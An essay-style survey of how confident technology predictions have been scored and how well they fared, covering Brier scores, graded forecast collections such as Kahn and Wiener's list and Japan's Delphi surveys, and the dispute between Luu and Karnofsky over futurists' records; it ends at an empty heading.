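# The track record of confident predictions of technological boom and doom

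## How a prediction is scored

For well over a century, scientists, engineers, business leaders and journalists have made confident public predictions about new technologies, including electric light, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, genetic engineering and industrial robots. Some promised abundance, some warned of catastrophe, and others dismissed the technology as a passing novelty. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, and a modest literature in psychology, statistics and the history of technology compares the predictions with what happened. Making this comparison requires some terminology and a little arithmetic.

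A *boom prediction* is a confident claim that a technology will bring large benefits or rapid change by some date. A *doom prediction* is a confident claim that a technology will bring large harm by some date. A *sceptical prediction* is a confident claim that a technology will not work, or will change little. *Navasky's Satire*, an old newspaper column by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, repeats a boom prediction and a sceptical one from the same decade. The boom prediction was that atomic energy would be "too cheap to meter". The sceptical one, made by England's astronomer royal in 1956, was that space travel was "utter bilge". A thoroughgoing sceptic expects little harm from a technology as well as little benefit, though sceptics are often mistaken for pessimists.

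### Two meanings of optimism

The word "optimist" can mean someone who expects a technology to advance quickly or someone who expects its effects to be good. A person can expect both fast progress and disaster. Many doom predictions require both, since a technology that never works is unlikely to do much harm.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, asking separately when machines would be able to do various things and how good or bad the long-run result would be. Good outcomes from superhuman AI seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3% of respondents. Sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists would discard most of the information in their answers, since 48% of the net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least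 a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

The link between speed and fear can also shift over time. A decade ago, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a blog post on AI risk, the debate about catastrophe often turned on whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Today even people who doubt the catastrophe often expect such AI within ten years or five. (The post's author suspects that the remaining quarrel is still mostly about timing of some sort.)

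A prediction about speed covers both whether a technology is feasible and when it will arrive. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser had read a great many old predictions, and his impression in *Futurism's Track Record* was that futurists did fairly well on what would become feasible, often gave dates that were too early, and showed little ability to foresee social consequences. If he is right, the same futurist can score well or badly depending on which part a grader picks.

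### What makes a prediction scorable

A grader needs a date, an outcome that an outsider can measure, and a stated degree of confidence.

If a prediction has no date, the forecaster can always ask for more time. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this as a classic defence of forecasters in trouble, along with the claim that the event almost happened. A date far in the future protects the forecaster almost as well. The time between a prediction and the date it is about is called the *forecast horizon*, and the futurist Herman Kahn favoured horizons of many decades. According to Nader, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked Kahn to "come back into this century so we can judge you."

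*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) discusses old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, some of which are easier to score than others. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to score because it is vague. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled it in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started counting at age 15.

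In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". Fortune (2008) included the remark in a list of dumb iPhone predictions. But Ballmer was talking about all 1.3 billion phones sold, of which he thought Apple might get 2% or 3%. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book on forecasting by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives the iPhone 42% of American smartphones but 6% of all mobile phones worldwide. Ballmer was badly wrong if he is scored on the American smartphone figure. The worldwide figure matches the market he was talking about, and it is two or three times his estimate. Even then, people can disagree about whether 6% is "significant", and he gave no date by which to judge the prediction.

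Forecasters often don't state their confidence, and when they do, they tend to use words rather than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run their office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and that his readers at the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his own colleagues, they gave him figures from 20% to 80%, according to Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). Other phrases have the same problem. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) lists "a real possibility" as covering anything from 22% to 89%.

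In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried to score vague forecasts, using 237 predicted events from fourteen documents on international politics. Several readers wrote down the probability that the document seemed to give each event, and other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened. When two judges both answered true or false, they agreed only 79% of the time. One prediction was about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took the document to imply probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50%, and one judge said the event had happened while the other said it had not.

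Graders of technology forecasts also disagree. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong had two groups of volunteers mark 172 statements about 2009 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One group's marks were 42% true or weakly true, and the other's were 30%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions right in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. Vague wording explains some of the disagreement, because writers read their own sentences more charitably than strangers do. Graders may also be wrong about which products were in use, and they differ on what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. That is a 50% hit rate if the halves count as separate predictions, and a miss if they count as one.

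Stating a prediction in numbers removes much of this trouble, but not all of it, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For machines that outdo humans at every task, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second.

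### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The *hit rate* is the share of a set of predictions that came true. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the predicted things happen: if a meteorologist announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on seventy of them, her calibration at that level is perfect. The *Brier score*, after a 1950 paper by G. W. Brier, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula for yes-or-no events, which with *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not) is

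Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose a futurist makes ten predictions, each at 90%, and five come true. The hit rate is 50%. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. If the futurist had said 50% each time, the hit rate would still have been 50%, but every prediction would have added 0.25 whether or not it came true, for a score of 0.25.

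The Brier score is strictly proper, which means, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, that forecasters worsen their expected score by stating anything but their real estimate. Someone who believes the chance is *p* and says *q* expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A pundit who believes the chance is 60% but announces 90% for effect should expect a worse score, 0.33 instead of 0.24.

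Brier scores are reported on two scales. Shortform describes a scale from 0 to 2, on which guessing scores 0.5, while *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls the 0-to-1 version the "Half-Brier Score". The 0-to-2 scale adds the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its opposite. For a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score, so the futurist's 0.41 becomes 0.82.

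The score also splits into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said in each group and the share that came true. The resolution part measures how far those shares differ from the overall share, in other words whether the forecaster could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty part depends only on the events: it is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. For ten events of which five happen:

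| Stated probabilities | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the five that happen, 10% for the rest | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no information about which events will happen. Real forecasts can come close to this. In the political documents that Lehner and colleagues scored, stated and actual frequencies differed by only 0.11 on average, which is respectable. Yet events that didn't happen had received an average probability of 52%, compared with 74% for those that did.

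A hit rate alone cannot show who was better calibrated. Muehlhauser points out that being right half the time means something different for a person who claimed 90% confidence than for one who claimed 50%. The difficulty of the questions also affects the hit rate. If one forecaster says 50% and is right half the time, and another says 99% about easier questions and is right 80% of the time, the second has the higher hit rate and even the better Brier score (0.20 against 0.25), but is worse calibrated. The second would have scored 0.16 by saying 80%. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known predictors, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and explained that Caplan mostly relied on very conservative predictions.

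The usual way to test forecasters' insight is to compare their accuracy with a benchmark that requires none. One such benchmark is the *no-change forecast*, which assumes that things will stay as they are. Another is random choice, which Tetlock could use in his early studies of experts because his questions had a fixed list of possible answers. Most old technology forecasts have no such list, and Muehlhauser found that a fair benchmark was seldom available.

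### When the disaster does not come

Suppose a worried scientist gives each of ten independent disasters a 10% chance. Each disaster then has a 90% chance of not happening, and 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. So by the scientist's own figures, there is about a 35% chance that none of the disasters happens, even though that result may make the scientist look like a crank.

A rival who gave each disaster 1% would have put the chance of a clean record at 90%, against 35% for the scientist, who gave each 10%. A clean record was therefore about 2.6 times as likely on the rival's figures, which makes it weak evidence for the rival. A single disaster among the ten would have given the scientist the better Brier score (0.090 against 0.098). On the scientist's figures, the chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after 29 quiet cases in a row. For a prophet who had given each of the ten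 disasters 90%, the chance of a clean record would have been one in ten billion.

All this assumes that the ten warnings are independent. If they rest on one shared assumption, they will be right or wrong together, the chance of a clean record rises towards 90%, and the ten count for little more than one. Boom predictions have the same weakness. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that a forecaster can present the continued improvement of computer chips as one prediction or as many, such as one for laptops and another for supercomputers.

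Scoring a failed warning also requires asking why the harm did not happen. A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that later evidence shows to be unfounded. A *self-defeating prediction* fails because people acted on it. Counting outcomes alone cannot distinguish a disaster that people averted from one that was never coming. In a *missed warning*, by contrast, the harm was real and someone pointed it out early, but nobody acted.

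### Lists of famous blunders

Much popular writing on this subject consists of lists of experts who were wrong. The best known is *The Experts Speak*, compiled by the journalist Victor Navasky. According to Nader, Navasky asked readers to send in examples of failed expertise, but not of successes. The publisher's page for the book advertises a couple of thousand errors, but judging the experts' record also requires knowing how many predictions they made in all. Two thousand errors would be a very poor record out of four thousand predictions but an excellent one out of two hundred thousand.

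Such lists can also make either camp look foolish. The three predictions about technology that Nader reprints from Navasky's research are all sceptical, and concern space travel, electric light and the aeroplane as a weapon against ships. A reader who generalised from them would believe every prediction of a boom, while one who saw only promises like free atomic power would conclude the opposite. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting work this way, with a few prescient forecasts cited on one side and a few badly wrong ones on the other.

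Picking cases by outcome can also favor forecasters of doom, because people who check forecasts only after a catastrophe will reward those who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the press celebrated economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 and credited them with superior ability. The paper uses a simulation to show what is wrong with that inference. One simulated forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", adds a large fixed amount to each of the first forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

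*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred possible disasters a 10% chance and ten occur, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a journalist who looks only at those ten will find that the forecaster thought every one of them unlikely. The collections most worth grading are therefore those whose compilers chose the predictions without first looking at how they turned out.

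## Large collections of technology forecasts, graded afterwards

An early study of this kind, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions from that period about new technologies and their effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. This test is fairly generous, because it gives credit for predictions that were still unfulfilled.

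General technical knowledge had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field had none. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, so the sceptics of the period had no clear advantage over the enthusiasts.

Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This may be partly because a predicted effect usually depends on the invention arriving and on people then using it as the forecaster imagined. If the invention has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of being used that way once it arrives, the predicted effect has a 25% chance of happening. Later studies have mostly graded predictions of inventions, which are easier to check, so they offer few direct tests of Wise's finding.

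### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations that they called very likely in the last third of the century. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports grades from eight experts from industry and universities, who independently marked each item from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") one that might still come true. Marks of 4 and 5 were for predictions that were just wrong or baffling.

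An item counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or better, and about 45% of the items passed. The rule was strict enough that an item failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, because the average was then 2.125.

The forecasts that received the highest marks were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining were among the worst. Albright sorted the items into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field had much more than half correct.

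Albright's explanation is that computing already had a visible trend in 1967, with components getting steadily better and cheaper. Better components made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment, learn and contribute improvements, which kept the trend going. Forecasters could therefore get much right by assuming that the trend would continue, but they had no similar trend in price or performance to extrapolate for human hibernation.

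Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thought Albright's method reasonable enough that a second grading would add little. But he noted that many items were ambiguous, and that the experts disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. He also noted that nobody in 1967 had asked other experts about the same hundred items, so there was no benchmark for how difficult they were.

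Muehlhauser was more interested in how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that for each of the hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or that they thought 90–95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That puts these 25 between about 17% and 83%, so the hundred more likely ones should all be above 83%.

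If Kahn and Wiener gave each item 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45. They would have done better, scoring 0.25, by giving every item 50%. On the milder reading they were still overconfident, but less so. In their defense, the book says it does not try to "predict" particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios and not its list of inventions. That seems the natural reading, since the list is headed "very likely".

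### Military technology for 2020

Forecasts about computing also had an advantage in a study of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts about warfare in 2020. They chose five bodies of work, including a military adventure novel, and extracted 81 statements about ground warfare. They rewrote statements that a technology was possible if research went well as flat assertions that it would be available.

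Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army graded the forecasts. They counted a technology as available if any country had built a system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Between four and ten of them judged each statement, and they could give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing judgement, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

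The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category was weapons fired at targets in direct view, at 0.50.

Albright's trend may explain this gap too, but the two kinds of forecast also differ in difficulty. One information forecast was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which was hard to get wrong in the late 1990s, while one weapons forecast was that an aircraft would carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious".

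### Forecasting methods and horizons

If trends made computing predictable, forecasters who use trends should do better than those who rely on opinion. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, although the reason was not clear from the data.

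A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years either way. Kott and Perconti give success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

Experts look better when timing is ignored, because the events they predicted happened more often than those predicted by any other method. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. Experts may know which projects are technically sound without knowing when anyone will pay for them.

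The work began as a project for the US Defense Department, and the project's team later enlarged the sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the larger sample contained 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and the team verified 1,055 of the forecasts.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a sequel commissioned by Muehlhauser, complicates the result about horizons. Mullins took forecasts of ten years or more from sixteen well-known reports, covering population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Of 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, Mullins could verify 435, and 152 of these (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. The success rate was similar at every horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty, and 36% for longer forecasts.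 The rule helps long forecasts, since it allows a nine-year error on a thirty-year forecast.

Extrapolated trends again did best, at 48%, apart from one document with seven forecasts. Expert opinion scored only 16%, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low score may reflect that report rather than the method. The report was also unusually hard to grade. For example, it forecast that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

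Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, 18%, compared with 37% for technology. This fits Wise's finding about effects only loosely, because economic forecasts often give exact figures, which are harder to get right than the arrival of an invention.

Two of Mullins's conclusions need correcting. The first is that every method beat random guessing. The benchmark was an imaginary forecaster who picks a year at random, up to 36 years ahead, for an event that can fall anywhere in a span of 59 years. This forecaster would succeed 21% of the time, while expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time in the sample used for the test. The statistical test checked only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method did better. Muehlhauser also did not find the model of a random guesser convincing.

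Yes-or-no predictions are much easier to compare with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions were right, a result that coin flips would match or beat about one time in twenty.

The second conclusion is that forecasters are as likely to name a date too early as too late, which Fye and colleagues also found. A timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. This was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, so the comparison leaves out the other 187. Mullins had also excluded twelve forecasts as outliers because their timing errors exceeded 23 years. Early and late dates may well balance among predictions that come true, but that is weak evidence about whether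 forecasters as a whole are too hopeful.

### Partial credit in Japan's surveys

The largest collection comes from Japan, where government-backed surveys have asked experts about the future of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer it again. This tends to bring their opinions closer together. The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics, many of them repeated from one survey to the next.

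Twelve expert panels judged about 70% of these topics to be fully or partially realised, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly.

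The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial successes about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey scores 68% with partial credit, slightly above the 1971 survey's 64%, but only 10% without it, far below the 1971 survey. That drop may reflect harder topics, since the later surveys included more basic science.

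The panels also used the label "partially realised" generously. In the 1992 survey, experts expected science to clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion by 2017, and to explain ageing and apply the knowledge in therapy by 2018. The panels marked both as partially realised by the end of 2009. These marks seem to mean only that research had made progress.

Some advances came much earlier than predicted. Experts in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the method, because reporting the median opinion leaves out the few people who see a breakthrough coming. For other advances, the predicted date kept moving later. The 1977 survey predicted a way of preventing the spread of cancer in 1993, the 1992 survey predicted it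 in 2007 or 2011, and the ninth survey, in 2009, predicted it in 2023.

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, but in electronics and communications a rival technology often met the need first. For example, experts had expected optical memory cards to be widely used for digital books, and fibre-optic gyrocompasses to be used for car navigation. They correctly predicted that people would want digital books and car navigation, but other devices ended up supplying them.

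The latest follow-up, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. Graders looked for press releases and news reports, polled experts about the doubtful cases, and then had specialists decide the final grades. About 70% of the topics were again fully or partly realised, even though the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier panels had marked as unrealised.

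### Why the hit rates cannot be averaged

The reported rates run from 14% to 76%, but the studies disagree about what a hit is.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
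| Mullins | 435 forecasts on several subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon, or within the range given | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Yokoo | Japanese survey topics, 1971–1992 | Full or partial realisation, whatever the date | About 70% |

The two studies that gave partial credit found the highest success rates, and the two that penalised predicted dates for being either too early or too late found the lowest. A technology that arrived ten years before its predicted date would count as a success for Kott and Perconti and usually as a failure for Mullins. Albright's panel passed about 45 of the hundred innovations in Kahn and Wiener's book, while Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and passed 12, or 37.5%.

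The accuracy rate in Kott and Perconti's study depends on what counts as correct. It rises from 76% to 81% if every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 counts, and to 89% if a statement counts whenever it pointed to a field where research has advanced and spending continues. The last measure is very lenient, because a forecast of a weapon that never works can count as correct for as long as governments keep funding the attempt. Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

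The studies also start with different sets of forecasts. Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to assess, and Mullins could not verify 43% of the forecasts that had seemed specific enough. The Japanese surveys kept some topics that were incompatible with each other, so not all of them could come true. Hit rates also don't count important technologies missing from the forecasts. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it didn't expect as from one it expected that never arrived.

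### How few of these are doom predictions

Most of these lists consist of things that someone hoped to build. Kahn and Wiener's hundred items are innovations, and the Japanese topics are largely goals for research and public services. Kott and Perconti's study covers weapons, but its forecasts concern whether the weapons would work, and it leaves out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, where one would expect the gravest warnings. A low hit rate on such lists is therefore mainly evidence against boom predictions, and does not show that people who predicted disaster were more accurate.

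The lists contain a few sceptical predictions, including at least five of the 81 military statements. Among these are forecasts that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s and that battlefield networks would be unable to distribute images. Some contradict other entries. For example, one author predicted that no ground or air platform would carry a laser weapon, while two others predicted the aircraft laser.

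Mullins comes closest to grading predictions of doom, because its sixteen reports include *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that warned of economic and ecological collapse, and *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, a pessimistic American government study from 1980. Two of three verified forecasts from the first succeeded, and 18 of 49 from the second. Three forecasts are too few to judge the first study, and many forecasts in the sample are simply quantities, such as a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, not predictions of disaster. Environmental forecasts as a group succeeded in 7 of 24 cases, compared with 47 of 128 for technology, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some forecasts may also have been counted as failures because the harm arrived sooner than predicted.

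## Graded records of individual futurists

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, also said in essays and interviews what they really expected to happen. The consultancy Arb Research graded these predictions in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022).

Arb did the work for Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that past thinkers had been poor at predicting the future. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that he wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three", looked up who they were, and tried no other authors. The choice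 may still favor accurate predictors, because a writer whose imagined futures soon looked silly would have been less likely to become one of the three.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three authors' non-fiction. Its staff found predictions by pattern matching and by reading, dropped those unrelated to technology, and worked with contractors to score the rest as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. They also rated difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for claims with no trend to support them.

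Most of the predictions had no date. In these cases Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's figures cover horizons of thirty years or more:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate | Technology only | Effects only | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
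| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

The hit rates leave out unclear cases, and the figures for effects come from subtracting the technology predictions from the totals. All three authors were better at predicting technology than its effects. Together they got 51% of the technology predictions right and 35% of the predictions about effects, which supports what Wise found in American predictions from 1890 to 1940. Scientific American separately reviewed Asimov's 1964 predictions and blamed several failures on a lack of will. For example, Asimov had expected a worldwide campaign for birth control, but opposition to contraception remained strong.

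Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in the same year that in about fifty years a person might be able to do business from Bali as easily as from London, but he had written in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel. He had one hit and one miss on the common cold, because he predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would conquer it.

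The difficulty ratings may be unreliable. Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on the rest, perhaps because the graders judged difficulty decades later, when they could know what had happened. Arb's description of the top rating includes the word "prescient", which few people would apply to a prediction that failed. One of Clarke's successes also lost its "difficult" label while Karnofsky was writing, and he disagreed with the change. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were rated difficult, were purely about technology, and had a date given by the author. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

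Graders can also be too harsh. Leech, who worked on the project, often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name.

Karnofsky judged the three writers collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Asimov impressed him most, because about half of his predictions were right and many were far from obvious, while Heinlein seemed unserious to him. Karnofsky thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence, as he believes Kahn and Wiener did with their hundred innovations. He did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the three writers were, so their hit rates don't measure their calibration.

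### Luu's grades

Later in 2022, Luu published much lower scores for a different set of people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results. Luu graded their predictions as written and counted near misses as misses. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% for *Futurewise*, from 1998. Most of the others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had been too vague or looked too far ahead for a useful score.

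Since nobody on the list did well, Luu added some people from memory who seemed to have decent records. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and scored 50%. Luu could not score Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s because they gave no dates, but found their general view of the internet's future uncannily accurate. The last addition was Caplan, who made cautious bets.

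Luu argues that the accurate forecasters did better because they knew their subjects in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. (Tetlock found something similar among political experts.) Dixon correctly foresaw that telephone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. But he also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, which should have made him doubt that anyone would want so many lines.

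The comparison cannot show that expertise made the second group more accurate, because Luu chose that group for its good results. A proper test would choose forecasters for their knowledge before looking at their scores. Luu acknowledges the possible bias, and also mentions that Steve Ballmer, who doesn't fit the pattern well, dismissed the iPhone even though his information was as good as what Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier.

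Yegge's score also depends heavily on the grading rule. Luu gives his predictions 4.5 out of 9 as written, but 7 or 8 out of 9 if being right about the general direction is enough.

### The argument between Luu and Karnofsky

Luu objects that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses along with the ambiguous cases. If every unclear case counts as a miss, Asimov's hit rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Even after this correction, which is the harshest possible, the three do much better than the futurists Luu graded, as Luu accepts.

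Luu also complains that many of Arb's hits were not really predictions, which is harder to correct for. One passage that Arb marked "unambiguously right" is a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another is a claim that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which would be true whether they did or not. Other hits are merely claims that a visible trend will continue. Luu gives no count of such cases, so their effect on the hit rates is unknown.

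Arb offered readers $5 for each cell in its spreadsheet they got changed, and some took up the offer. For instance, Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, but downgraded this to ambiguous after a reader objected. Paying for corrections does not, however, settle which statements should count as predictions.

Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear numerical standard for a good record, and invites readers to judge the predictions for themselves. He also argues that his case does not need a good record, because forecasts about AI that are only as good as Heinlein's would be enough to take the idea of a "most important century" seriously. This is a low standard, since Heinlein got just one of seventeen difficult predictions right. A 6% chance of something enormous may well deserve attention, but mainly because the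 stakes are so large.

Karnofsky adds that today's AI forecasts should be better than the Big Three's casual remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. Luu replies that stated probabilities help only if they come from an understanding of the subject. In a model that Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Luu thinks the estimate of that fall in price came from "thin air".

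### Kurzweil's many scores

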